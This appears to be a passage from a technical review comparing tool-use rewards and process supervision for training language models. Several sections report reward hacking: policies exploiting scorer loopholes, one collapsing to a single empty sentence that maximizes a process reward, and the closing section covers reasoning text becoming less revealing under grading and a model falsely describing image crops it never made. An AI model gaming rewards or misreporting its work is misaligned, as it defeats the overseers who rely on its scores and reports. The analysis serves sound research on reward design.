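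ToolVision's rule can still reward tool use when the model was right only by luck. For example, a model might answer a question correctly on 8 of 16 attempts without tools, then call a tool on all 8 later attempts and answer correctly on only 2. The question would still qualify for the full bonus even though the model's accuracy had halved.

Both systems fix their labels before reinforcement learning. As the model improves, it may no longer need a tool on some questions, but it still earns a bonus for calling one. HDPO avoids outdated labels by comparing the current model's own attempts. However, if the model guesses correctly without a tool in just one attempt, HDPO penalizes every correct attempt in the group that made a useful tool call.

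## ToolRL and MUA-RL: scoring only the calls, or only the finished task

Metis and ParaAgent use two scores in one training run, but a developer can instead use only one. ToolRL scores only the model's tool calls and ignores what its replies say. MUA-RL gives a reward of 1 if the model completes the whole task and 0 otherwise, regardless of which calls it made. Neither design needs a weight to balance the tool score against the answer score.

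### ToolRL compares each call with a reference

In *ToolRL*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025) trained models with GRPO on 4,000 examples for which they already had the correct tool calls. They split longer tasks into single steps and put the earlier dialogue in the prompt, so every step has its own reference. The reward is

$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{correct}}, \qquad R_{\text{correct}} = 6\cdot\frac{r_{\text{name}} + r_{\text{param}} + r_{\text{value}}}{S_{\max}} - 3$$

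$R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the output has the required parts in the right order and 0 otherwise. For one reference call with $k$ arguments, $r_{\text{name}}$ is 1 if the model picks the right tool. $r_{\text{param}}$ is the number of argument names that the model's call and the reference call share, divided by the number that appear in either. $r_{\text{value}}$ is the number of arguments with exactly the right value, and $S_{\max} = 2 + k$ is the highest possible total of these three scores.

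In the earlier weather example, the reference call's arguments are Paris and Celsius, so $S_{\max} = 4$. The last column shows the same call's score in MATCH, which gives no credit for arguments unless the tool is right.

| Model's call | Name + argument names + values | $R_{\text{correct}}$ in ToolRL | Score in MATCH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather, Paris, Celsius | 1 + 1 + 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Weather, London, Celsius | 1 + 1 + 1 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
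| Weather, "Paris, France", Celsius | 1 + 1 + 1 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Weather, Paris, no unit | 1 + 0.5 + 1 | 0.75 | 0.4 |
| Air quality, Paris, Celsius | 0 + 1 + 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

Including the format point, the call for London earns 2.5 out of a possible 4. Under an all-or-nothing rule, it would earn the same as a call to a random tool, so GRPO could not reinforce it more than the random call.

The wording of the model's reply doesn't affect the reward, but the formula has a loophole. Because $r_{\text{name}}$ compares sets of tool names, it doesn't penalize a second call to the same tool. A model unsure of the city could ask for both Paris and London and still get the full score. MATCH has the same loophole because it doesn't penalize unmatched calls.

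### What ToolRL gained

Qian and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and one Llama model with 3 billion. The table shows averages across the four models. BFCL and API-Bank test tool calls. Bamboogle tests only final answers to multi-step questions, for which the models can use a web search tool that they never used in training.

| Benchmark | Before training | Imitation of the same 4,000 examples | ToolRL |
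|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL V3 | 29.1 | 40.8 | 50.4 |
| API-Bank | 46.3 | 47.2 | 63.5 |
| Bamboogle | 44.2 | 38.0 | 57.0 |

The Bamboogle result matters most here because it shows that rewarding only the calls can also improve the final answers. But most of the improvement came from the smaller models. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose only from 69.6% to 72.0%, or three more right answers out of 125.

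The comparison with imitation makes ToolRL look somewhat better than it is, because imitation left the 7-billion-parameter model worse than before on all three benchmarks and cut its Bamboogle score to 30.4%. For the Llama model, imitation and ToolRL scored almost the same on BFCL.

Rewarding single-step matches also did little for long tasks. On BFCL's multi-turn questions, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 18.1%, and the other three models scored below 4%. When Liu and colleagues repeated the 7-billion-parameter run for MATCH, they got a similar overall score (57.7% against 58.4%) but only 11.3% on multi-turn questions.

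### Changing the weights

Qian and colleagues also varied the relative weight of format and correctness. In the original reward, correctness spans six points and format spans one. One variant cut the correctness span to two points. Another started with the two-point span, then after 30 steps restored the six-point span and halved the format reward. A third shifted the weight gradually over the whole run. They separately tested a correctness score that gives credit only when all calls match exactly. The table gives overall BFCL accuracy.

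| Reward | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 3B | Llama 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.2 | 53.0 | 44.1 |
| Smaller span for correctness | 39.5 | 51.8 | 42.5 |
| Abrupt change after 30 steps | 38.9 | 50.7 | 41.3 |
| Gradual change | 45.7 | 53.8 | 46.9 |
| Exact match only | 36.7 | 51.4 | 36.0 |

ToolRL concludes that correctness should carry more weight than format, that changing these weights abruptly hurts, and that finer scoring helps. The evidence for finer scoring is the most consistent, because two intermediate levels of strictness also scored below the original reward on all three models.

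The conclusions about weights are less secure. By the published formula, the gradual version starts with equal spans for format and correctness and ends with correctness's span at three times format's, half the ratio in the original reward. Yet it did as well as the original or better, so a low weight on correctness can't be the only reason the other variants did worse. (The accompanying text describes the weights as ending at their original values, which doesn't match the formula.) Each result also appears to come from a single run.

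The smallest model mostly got worse at recognizing when none of the available tools fitted the request. It recognized 56% of these cases with the original version, but only 16% with the smaller span, 11% with the abrupt change and 12% with exact matching. Its accuracy on ordinary calls hardly moved. A bonus for longer reasoning did even more harm, cutting the share of these cases it recognized to under 5% and overall accuracy to 33.2%.

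In ToolRL's abrupt change, both stages reward the form and content of tool calls. ToolRL doesn't test the switch ToolsRL makes, from rewarding tool use to rewarding answers, so the failure of the abrupt change isn't evidence against that kind of two-stage training.

### Other valid routes

In *TIER*, Kulkarni, Lu and colleagues (2026) object that rewards based on reference solutions require someone to annotate every solution and penalize valid alternatives. The weather example contains two such alternatives. A call for "Paris, France" probably returns the same forecast as a call for "Paris", but it scores no better than a call for London. If the tool uses Celsius by default, leaving out the unit doesn't change the result, but it lowers the score more than naming the wrong city does.

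The order of calls raises the same problem. In a refund case, the reference calls might look up the purchase first and the refund policy second. A model that starts with the policy can end up with the same information, but ToolRL scores its first step as a call to the wrong tool. Each training example covers only one step, so the reward can't reflect whether the model's order would have worked.

The Tool-Zero system (Zeng et al., 2025) changes how strict this kind of matching is from one training stage to the next, according to Liu and colleagues. A model that took a different route would lose less reward in a lenient stage but would still be penalized in full in a strict one.

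MATCH addresses another fault in ToolRL, which gives credit for correct arguments even when the model calls the wrong tool. In the table above, the air-quality call scores as high as the weather call for London. This credit grows with the number of arguments. A call to the wrong tool with eight correct arguments scores 2.4 out of 3 under ToolRL and zero under MATCH.

Liu and colleagues combined their gated reward with a curriculum. In each pass through the data, the model trains on examples of about average difficulty for its current ability, plus the hardest 30% of those above that range. They also tested the rewards without the curriculum, always on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

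| Reward | API-Bank, all data | API-Bank, curriculum | BFCL, all data | BFCL, curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | 60.5 | 64.8 | 53.9 | 57.4 |
| ToolRL's sum | 64.3 | 65.3 | 57.7 | 60.1 |
| MATCH's gated levels | 66.7 | 72.2 | 59.6 | 62.9 |

MATCH's reward scores highest in every column. Without the curriculum, its lead over ToolRL's summed reward is about two points, which could be chance on API-Bank's roughly 600 questions. With the curriculum, the lead grows to 6.9 points on API-Bank and 2.8 on BFCL. The gate may not account for all of this lead, because MATCH also requires every argument value to be right before it gives credit for any of them.

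Rewarding only the tool name, again with the curriculum, gave 64.2% on API-Bank, close to the 65.3% from ToolRL's more detailed summed reward. Adding the argument names raised this to 69.5%, and the full reward, which also scores the argument values, reached 72.2%.

None of this answers the objection about valid routes, and MATCH is harsher on some of them. If two tools can supply the same forecast, ToolRL gives partial credit for calling the one the reference doesn't use, but MATCH gives none.

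### MUA-RL rewards only a completed task

In *MUA-RL*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), mostly at the Chinese delivery company Meituan, dropped the reference calls. Their model acts as a customer-service agent for a shop or an airline. It talks to a customer, played by GPT-4o, for up to 30 turns and uses tools to read and change a working database. The reward is 1 if the agent completes the task within the rules of its system prompt and 0 otherwise.

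Zhao and colleagues give two main arguments for this reward. First, it doesn't depend on the course of the conversation or the order of the calls, so the model can take any route to the right outcome. Second, the model can't raise its reward through tidy formatting or correct call syntax, because only task success is rewarded. They add that a complex reward may discourage trial and error, and that rewarding only the outcome leads the model to explore more boldly and learn behaviour that carries over to other tasks.

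Before reinforcement learning, the model was trained to imitate about 2,000 synthetic conversations. The table shows results for the 32-billion-parameter version (Qwen3-32B). TAU1 and TAU2 are two editions of a customer-service benchmark, and ACEBench tests agents on several everyday tasks.

| Test | Before training | Imitation only | Reinforcement learning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAU1 retail | 47.6 | 58.9 | – | 72.6 |
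| TAU1 airline | 18.5 | 36.0 | – | 46.5 |
| TAU2 retail | 50.2 | 58.2 | 61.6 | 67.3 |
| TAU2 airline | 23.5 | 31.1 | 41.0 | 45.4 |
| TAU2 telecom | 24.8 | 19.3 | 28.1 | 28.3 |
| BFCL multi-turn | 19.6 | 26.0 | 19.3 | 28.4 |
| ACEBench agent | 72.5 | 76.6 | – | 82.5 |

The retail and airline gains are large, and on TAU1 the model beat GPT-4.1, which scored 66.5 on retail and 42.5 on airline. But Zhao and colleagues trained on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from TAU1. Its test set has the same number of each, and they don't mention holding any back. The TAU1 scores may therefore include tasks the model trained on, and TAU2 covers the same two domains.

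Telecom, BFCL and ACEBench are better tests of whether the learning carries over. On these, the fully trained model scored 3.5, 8.8 and 10.0 points higher than the original, respectively. On BFCL, reinforcement learning without imitation gave no improvement, and reinforcement learning after imitation lowered the 8-billion-parameter version's score by 0.8 points.

Imitation probably helps because training with an all-or-nothing reward requires some successful attempts. The untrained 8-billion-parameter model completed 11% of the TAU1 airline tasks. If every task had that success rate, 39% of groups of eight attempts would contain no success and so produce no update. The true share would be higher because tasks vary in difficulty.

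As training went on, the model used three general-purpose tools less (a calculator, a tool for writing down thoughts, and a transfer to a human agent), even though calls carried no penalty. The number of turns rose at first and then settled at 21 to 23.

TAU1 normally also requires the agent to tell the customer certain facts, such as how many items of clothing are in stock. Zhao and colleagues removed this requirement because they found that it interfered with learning correct tool use. The reward therefore depends on what the tools accomplished, not on what the model told the customer. In that respect, MUA-RL resembles the first stage of ToolsRL more than an answer-only baseline, although it scores the combined effect of all the calls.

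Zhao and colleagues never trained a version with a reward for individual calls, so their results show that an outcome reward can work but not whether it works better than rewarding calls. The BFCL multi-turn test is the only measure the two papers share. On it, ToolRL raised a 7-billion-parameter model from 4.3% to 18.1%, and MUA-RL raised an 8-billion-parameter model from 11.8% to 14.6%. The models, training data and ways of calling tools all differ, so ToolRL's larger gain doesn't settle which reward is better.

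### A calculator without a reward of its own

A small arithmetic experiment supports the view that rewarding outcomes is enough to keep a model using a useful tool. In *Learning to Use Tools*, Xu and Wang (2026) trained a model on Countdown, a game in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target. For example, 99, 11, 46 and 48 can make 44 as (99 − 11)/(48 − 46). The model first imitated examples with calculator calls, then trained with a reward that depended only on its final expression.

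The model's calculator use rose from less than one call per attempt to about one, and its accuracy rose with it. Training used RLOO, an algorithm that compares each attempt with the average of the others in its group. After 100 steps, the model solved 56.6% of new problems on the first try, up from 35.8%. A version without the calculator rose from 26.4% to 50.6%.

The calculator thus added 9.4 points before reinforcement learning and 6.0 points after it, even though the model called it more often after training. Xu and Wang also report a gain of about ten points, but that compares 200 steps with the calculator to 100 steps without it.

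Some of the calls may have only confirmed what the model had already worked out. In the published solution for 44, the model had already calculated 88/2 = 44 before it called the calculator. It learned this habit from the imitation data, where Xu and Wang had added a confirming call to examples whose answers were already right.

The result also depended on the algorithm. With GRPO, accuracy and calculator use collapsed after roughly 30 steps, and the version saved at that point solved 44.8%. Xu and Wang attribute the collapse to dividing by each group's standard deviation, which becomes unstable when nearly all attempts earn the same reward. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that discards groups in which every attempt is right or every attempt is wrong. It discarded 60.7% of the groups and reached 66.0%. The runs also differed in learning rate and other settings, so the filtering may not explain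 the whole difference.

### When training on outcomes breaks down

Tool calls can receive negative credit under an outcome reward, and *When Credit Turns Against Tools* also examines what makes this worse. One cause is a common averaging method that weights every token equally, so longer trajectories count more.

Suppose a correct and an incorrect trajectory have the same number of turns, with advantages of +1 and −1. The correct one has 200 tool-call tokens out of 1,000, and the incorrect one has 300 out of 3,000. The average credit for tool calls is (0.2 − 0.1)/2 = +0.05 if each trajectory counts equally, but (200 − 300)/4,000 = −0.025 if each token counts equally. In the training run the study analysed, this effect turned positive tool credit negative in 73.6% of batches.

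The remedy, called TACA, has three parts:

- If the average advantage of the tool-call tokens in a group is negative, TACA raises all of them by the same amount until the average is zero. With 40 tool-call tokens at +1 and 80 at −1, the average is −1/3, so the two values become +1.33 and −0.67. Calls in correct trajectories keep their lead over calls in incorrect ones.
- TACA compares the average reward of attempts with and without a tool. It then adjusts the advantage of the marker that opens a call or an answer, in favour of whichever did better on that question.
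- TACA stores calls from trajectories that ended correctly and trains the model to reproduce them later.

The table compares TACA with the multi-turn version of GRPO that it modifies. The mathematics figures are averages over six benchmarks, the programming figure is a score on unit tests, and WebShop is a simulated shopping site.

| Model and task | GRPO | TACA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 28.6 | 33.2 |
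| Qwen2.5-3B, mathematics | 39.9 | 43.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 42.6 | 46.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, mathematics | 13.6 | 15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, programming | 42.0 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, WebShop tasks completed | 56.8 | 67.2 |

On the smallest Qwen model, removing any one part reduced the 4.6-point gain in mathematics by between 2.7 and 3.0 points. These losses add up to more than the whole gain, so the parts seem to depend on one another.

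TACA still gets all of its information about quality from the final result, without comparing calls with references or asking a judge about them. Its success is therefore evidence against the usual way of spreading an outcome reward over a trajectory, but not against rewarding outcomes.

Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, describe a more sudden failure. When trained with reinforcement learning alone, some models abruptly performed worse and stopped producing properly structured tool calls. Hao and colleagues trace this to spikes in the probability of certain control tokens, which mark the structure of a model's output. They found that the models could still use tools, but the formatting errors kept this ability from showing.

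A reward for matching calls might not prevent this. ToolRL's format term rewards correct markers, but if every attempt in a group has the same broken format and no readable call, all the rewards are equal and GRPO has no signal to learn from.

To remedy this, Hao and colleagues bring imitation back during reinforcement learning. Interleaving the two was more stable and more effective than applying them at the same time. In ToolsRL's experiments, two objectives also worked better in separate stages than added together, although Hao and colleagues add imitation rather than a tool score. They had little training data because few open environments can check tool calls automatically, and they didn't test whether more data would change the result.

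### What makes a completed task hard to fake

MUA-RL's reward is hard to earn without good tool use because the model can change the database only through tool calls. If a customer wants to exchange a blue jacket for a green one, the model has to find the order, pick the right item and make a valid call. It can't recall the order number from its training data, and it has little chance of guessing it.

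This also removes the main reason tool use might decline under an outcome reward. In the idealized formula of Hu, Lee and colleagues, tool use grows as long as attempts with a tool are more accurate than attempts without one. When a task requires a change to the database, attempts without a tool never succeed, so even a model that uses tools poorly does better with them. This isn't guaranteed in Countdown, where a model that learns to do the arithmetic itself no longer needs the calculator.

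The protection covers only what the program checks. Suppose a customer asks for a refund that the rules forbid, so the database should stay unchanged. If the program compares only the database, an agent that looks up the rules and refuses gets the same reward as one that does nothing. The same problem affects requests for information once the program no longer checks what the agent says. An agent could also make the right exchange but quote the wrong price and still earn the full reward.

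Programs fall somewhere in between, because tests check what a program does but may cover only easy cases, as in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

A research report leaves no final state to check, so a person or a model has to read and grade it. If the grader is a model without a reference answer, style can sway the grade. A model that is free to take any route can then skip searching and earn reward for persuasive prose, though it still earns none for call syntax. ToolRL's method doesn't easily solve this problem, because an open research question rarely has a single correct query to use as the reference.

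## Tool supervision compared with process supervision

Tool supervision resembles process supervision, an older method from research on mathematical reasoning. Process supervision gives a model feedback on the individual steps of a solution, while outcome supervision judges only the final answer. Tool and process supervision address the same weakness of answer rewards, which is that a model can reach a right answer through bad work or a wrong answer after mostly good work.

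### Marking the first mistake

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) compared the two kinds of feedback on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Annotators read the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, then marked the first step with a major mistake, meaning a false statement or a move the model would have to undo to reach the right answer. Steps before that one counted as correct, and that step and all later ones as incorrect. This produced 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

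They used these labels to train a process reward model, a network that estimates after each step the probability that all the work so far is correct. They also trained an outcome reward model, which needs no step labels because it is trained only on whether the final answer was right.

At test time, a 70-billion-parameter model generated 96 solutions per problem, and the scores helped to choose one. The scores also guided training. The model generated 96 candidates for the next step, kept the one that the process reward model scored highest, and continued from there. It then learned to imitate the solutions built this way. When training used the outcome reward model, it learned to imitate the highest-scoring of 96 whole solutions.

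| Training | How one of 96 solutions was chosen | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitation, then final-answer reward | Most common answer | 20.2% | 12.1% |
| Imitation | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
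| Imitation, then process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Both reward models reduced hidden mistakes far more than the final-answer reward did, but the step labels added almost nothing. The gaps between the two reward models are much smaller than the disagreement among annotators. In the last row, the share of right answers with a wrong step is 0.5% if two annotators had to agree on the mistake and 7.1% if one was enough.

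Uesato and colleagues found a likely reason. The outcome reward model's scores agreed more closely with the human step labels than with the outcome labels it was trained on. The process reward model also started from the outcome reward model's weights.

Every method in the table starts by training the model to imitate human-written solutions, which Uesato and colleagues count as a form of process supervision. When they skipped imitation and trained on final answers alone, 19.8% of the solutions with correct answers contained a wrong step. Some information about good steps therefore mattered, but the human-written solutions supplied most of it.

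### 800,000 step labels

In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison with a stronger model, harder problems and far more labels. Labellers rated steps as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first incorrect one. The training set has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. To find errors that the process reward model missed, the researchers mostly showed labellers wrong solutions that it had rated highly. In a simulation with smaller models, this selection method made each label about 2.6 times as useful.

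They scored a solution by multiplying its step probabilities:

$$\text{score} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i$$

Ten steps with a probability of 0.95 each give a score of 0.60. If one of them drops to 0.2, the score falls to 0.13, so one doubtful step can give a long solution a low score.

Lightman and colleagues used these scores only to choose among finished solutions, and deliberately did not use them to train the model that wrote the solutions. The table shows how often the chosen solution was right when choosing from 1,860 solutions per problem on MATH and 100 per problem on the exam questions.

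| Method of choosing | MATH, 500 problems | Recent exams, 234 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Process reward model | 78.2% | 72.9% |
| Outcome reward model | 72.4% | 63.8% |
| Most common answer | 69.6% | 61.3% |

The two reward models were trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a controlled comparison with smaller models. They used the large process reward model to label solutions and trained every small reward model on the same set. Process supervision still performed better at every amount of data they tested.

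This is good evidence that step labels help a scorer identify sound solutions, but weaker evidence about reinforcement learning, because choosing among samples doesn't change the model that generates them. A policy trained on the scores can learn to produce text that differs from the scorer's training data and that the scorer rates too highly.

### What happens when a policy trains on step scores

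Step labels have become easier to produce since 2023. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a way to make them without annotators. A model continues the solution several times from a given step, and the step's score is the share of continuations that reach the right answer. If six of eight continuations succeed, the step scores 0.75. The score estimates how likely the model is to reach the right answer from that step, so an incorrect step can still score well if the model usually corrects the mistake later. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) reports that a scorer that writes out its assessment needed only 8,000 step labels to beat conventional scorers trained on orders of magnitude more.

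Process reward scores can be unsafe to train on even when the labels are easier to collect. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested the safety of such scores in *Reward Under Attack*, using two open process reward models, Skywork and Qwen. Skywork estimates the chance of success after each step, so a solution's reward is the score of its last step, $R = r_n$. Qwen is designed to find the first error, so the reward is the lowest step score, $R = \min_i r_i$.

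On existing solutions, both seemed immune to style. Rewording a solution or changing its length almost always moved the score by less than 0.1. They were less reliable on content. When Tiwari and colleagues paired a solution with an unrelated question, the score fell by an average of only 0.20 with Skywork and 0.32 with Qwen. (Their text describes Skywork as the stricter of the two on this test, which doesn't fit these averages.)

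They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with GRPO on problems from AIME 2024, using only one scorer's reward in each run. With the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model as the scorer, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to write the same sentence for every problem: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

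Taking the minimum over step scores helps to explain this collapse. Adding a step can lower the minimum but never raise it, so the safest solution is a sentence with no claims in it. The policy learned to produce the same kind of empty opener that fooled Qwen2.5-72B as an answer judge, even though this scorer was built to check individual steps.

The Skywork run failed in a different way. On new problems, the trained policy's solutions scored 0.641 on average, compared with 0.246 before training. After GPT-4o reworded them without changing the mathematics, they scored 0.472. Tiwari and colleagues therefore attribute 43% of the gain to style:

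$$\frac{0.641 - 0.472}{0.641 - 0.246} = \frac{0.169}{0.395} \approx 0.43$$

The other 57% remained after the rewording, but it can't reflect much better mathematics, since the policy wrote elaborate but incorrect solutions and accuracy stayed near zero.

Neither tests on existing text nor a search for short token strings that inflate the score had given much warning of this. A string of 100 tokens raised the small Skywork model's average score on flawed solutions from 0.24 to 0.95, but the same attack lowered Qwen's score. Yet Qwen collapsed faster and more completely in training.

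The experiment is a hard case for process supervision because the problems were far too difficult for the policy, which left few correct solutions to reinforce, and no part of the reward checked the final answer. Tiwari and colleagues recommend checking both the process and the final answer. *PAPO* (2026) does this by computing separate advantages for the outcome and process scores. It compares process scores only among correct solutions, so an empty sentence earns no process credit. The method did better in 28 of 30 comparisons across five model configurations and six benchmarks, but its tests did not include tool use.

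### StepTool scores each call

Tool use makes it harder to define a correct step. *PRO-Step* (2026) points out that a step in a search task combines reasoning with retrieved passages, so a scorer has to check both that the reasoning is sound and that the passages support it.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *StepTool*, made the tool call itself the step. With $T$ steps, of which the last is the final answer, the reward at step $t$ is

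$$\hat r_t = \begin{cases} \alpha\cdot \text{SuccCalling}_t + \text{Contribution}_t & t < T \\ \text{IsSolved} & t = T \end{cases}$$

SuccCalling is 1 if the call worked and 0 otherwise. Rules check the tool name and arguments, and GPT-4 then checks the tool's response for signs of failure. Contribution is GPT-4's rating, from 0 to 5, of how much the call helped the final answer. IsSolved is based on GPT-4's judgment of whether the user's request was solved. Yu and colleagues rescale the rewards to a common range, and $\alpha$ balances the two call scores.

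The advantage of a call then depends on its own reward and those that follow:

$$A_t = \hat r_t + \gamma \hat r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{T-t}\hat r_T - V(s_t)$$

$V(s_t)$ is a second network's prediction of the total, and $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later rewards. The implementation uses PPO with a smoothed version of this formula.

The table shows the share of tasks completed by a 7-billion-parameter model. The first three columns are parts of ToolBench, a benchmark of everyday requests that each need one to six tools. ToolLens is a separate test.

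| Training | ToolBench I1 | ToolBench I2 | ToolBench I3 | ToolLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 50.6 | 47.1 | 40.4 | 40.2 |
| PPO, final reward only | 50.9 | 46.6 | 40.2 | 39.2 |
| StepTool | 61.1 | 56.6 | 45.9 | 47.3 |

StepTool beat the final-reward version by 5.7 to 10.2 points. GPT-4 both supplied the training labels and judged completion in the tests, so StepTool may partly have learned GPT-4's preferences. However, the share of listed relevant tools that the model called supports the result. It was 7 to 9 percentage points higher for StepTool than for the final-reward version.

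The baseline also differs from StepTool in more than its reward. It treats the task as a single step and applies the reward only to that step, so it may not have trained the intermediate calls. A fairer test kept StepTool's optimization and set the rewards for intermediate calls to zero. Performance dropped clearly, which suggests that those rewards contributed to StepTool's results.

In StepTool, GPT-4 rates each call's contribution with the final answer in view but no reference answer. If a search finds the right price but the model ignores it and invents another, the search may get a low rating because it contributed nothing to the answer. The ratings therefore separate the calls from one another more fully than from the final answer.

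### Ranking failed attempts

A system from 2026 uses process scores only where the outcome reward has the least to offer. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters*, the report on a 35-billion-parameter agent, describes a specialist tool-calling model that later served as one of the agent's teachers. Each task has a list of criteria, $\mathcal{R}$, and a language model checks how many of them an attempt meets:

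$$r_i^{\text{proc}} = \frac{\text{criteria met}}{|\mathcal{R}|}, \qquad A_i = A_i^{\text{out}} + 0.5\cdot\mathbb{1}[r_i^{\text{out}} = 0]\,A_i^{\text{proc}}$$

The outcome reward $r_i^{\text{out}}$ is 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise. The process advantage compares failed attempts only with each other. A successful attempt already meets every criterion, so the report argues that giving it a process score would count the same success twice.

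Suppose one of four attempts succeeds and the others meet 8, 5 and 2 of 10 criteria.

| Attempt | Outcome advantage | Process advantage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | +1.73 | Not used | +1.73 |
| Failure, 8 of 10 | −0.58 | +1.22 | +0.04 |
| Failure, 5 of 10 | −0.58 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Failure, 2 of 10 | −0.58 | −1.22 | −1.19 |

The failed attempt that came closest to succeeding ends up with a slightly positive advantage, so the update mildly reinforces it. If all four attempts fail, the outcome advantages are zero, but the process scores still rank the attempts. This matters for this system because it trained on just 64 hard tasks that an earlier version had often nearly completed.

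The report calls this a PAPO-style advantage, but *PAPO* ranks the correct attempts and this system ranks the failed ones. The tasks may explain the difference. A correct answer to a mathematics problem can rest on faulty steps, so correct attempts can still differ in quality. In the tool tasks, every successful attempt meets all the criteria, so the criteria can't be used to rank the successes.

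The report gives no results for a version trained without the process score, so it's unclear how much this ranking helped. After both imitation and reinforcement learning, the model scored 82.5 on TAU2, up from 32.5 in the developers' own test of the base model. But the base model's official score is 81.2, so most of that gain may come from a difference in test set-up. On VitaBench, another test of everyday service tasks, the score rose from 26.0 to 44.2.

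Despite its name, the process score is a single number for the whole attempt. GRPO can use it to rank failed attempts by how close they came to succeeding, but not to identify which call went wrong.

### One trajectory with a wasted call

A model has to read the phone number on the door of a van in a large photograph. It first crops the van, which scores 0.8, then a patch of empty pavement, which scores 0, and finally the door, which scores 1. It correctly identifies the door crop as the useful one but misreads a digit, so its answer is wrong.

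For simplicity, suppose that every kind of score averages 0.5 and that an advantage is the score minus this average, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

| Reward | Van crop | Pavement crop | Door crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| ToolsRL's tool reward | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Each call's own score | +0.3 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Each call's score plus all later rewards | −0.2 | −0.5 | 0 |

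The outcome reward penalizes two good crops because of a misread digit. ToolsRL's reward corrects this, but it also reinforces the pavement crop. Dong and colleagues score every image but give only one reward per trajectory, based on the best image and the one the model names. Their general objective sums a reward for every turn, but the specific rewards they define are not given per turn. This feedback is more informative than a reward based only on the answer, but the credit still applies to the whole trajectory.

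The pavement crop doesn't lower the total, because the reward would also be 1 without it. An average over calls, as in CodeV, would be 0.6 with the pavement crop and 0.9 without it. A reward given once per trajectory can therefore discourage waste by favouring attempts that avoid it, but only if the group includes such attempts.

Scoring each call separately penalizes only the wasted call. The last row adds later rewards to each call's own, as in StepTool, without discounting. The van crop gets 0.8, the next two calls get 0 and 1, and the wrong answer gets 0, so the crop's total is 1.8. The predicted total was 2.0 (0.5 for each of the three calls and for the answer), so the crop's advantage is negative even though the crop was good. Rewarding every step therefore doesn't guarantee that each step is credited only for its own quality.

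### Where the two methods differ

| | Process supervision in mathematics | ToolsRL's first stage | StepTool |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is scored | A step of reasoning text | The image a call produces | A call and its result |
| Source of correctness | Annotators, or a model trained on their labels | A known box, orientation or position | Rules and GPT-4 |
| Labels | 9,856 to 800,000 human step labels | Up to 23,000 examples with automatic or existing labels | GPT-4 ratings of every trajectory |
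| What gets the credit | The chosen step, or the whole solution | The whole trajectory | Each call, including later rewards |
| Known or likely exploits | Favoured style, empty text | Redundant calls, tasks that need no tool | Calls that look useful to GPT-4 |

The source of the correctness judgment matters most for reward gaming. A program can measure the overlap between a crop and a box, which the model's wording can't change, but a scorer of reasoning has only the wording to judge. Exact checks still have loopholes. Dong and colleagues could close theirs by removing the upright pages, but a scorer's preference for a certain style is harder to locate.

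Some tool supervision lacks this advantage. RLTR's completeness judge reads the question and the whole trajectory, much as a process reward model reads a solution, and may have similar weaknesses. CodeV's judge is less exposed to them because it never sees the policy's prose.

ToolsRL's labels are easy to produce only because its tools have known targets. For other tools, a developer could in principle estimate a call's value by continuing the trajectory from that call several times. Eight continuations for each of ten calls would add 80 partial trajectories, each with its own searches or database changes to run.

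The row on credit doesn't always distinguish tool supervision from process supervision, because a method can score each step without assigning credit step by step. Uesato and colleagues used their scores to select individual steps for the model to imitate, so the scores acted on one step at a time. Tiwari and colleagues reduced all the step scores to one number, which GRPO applied to the whole solution, as it does with ToolsRL's reward.

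Tool supervision also leaves part of the work unchecked, so it misses errors such as the misread digit in the van example. A process reward model might flag that error if it could see the image.

### Leaving the reasoning text unscored

Scoring actions instead of reasoning may also keep a model's reasoning text, or chain of thought, useful to people who read it to learn why the model acted as it did. If a grader rewards that text for looking sound, the policy may learn to write text that scores well, and the text may then reveal less about how the model reached its decision. OpenAI states in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that its graders do not see the chain of thought.

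The Skywork run illustrates part of this risk, since the policy learned to write wrong solutions that the scorer rated more highly. It is not direct evidence of concealment, because Tiwari and colleagues measured whether the solutions were correct, not whether they reflected how the policy reached its answers.

The founding studies, by contrast, argued for supervising the reasoning. Uesato and colleagues hoped that steps people can follow would make deceptive or unethical strategies easier to detect. Lightman and colleagues considered process supervision safer because it directly rewards reasoning that people have endorsed. Outcome rewards can also leave reasoning unreliable, as shown by the 19.8% of right answers that contained a wrong step. A score for actions alone would not directly penalize false descriptions, such as Thyme's accounts of image crops it had never made.

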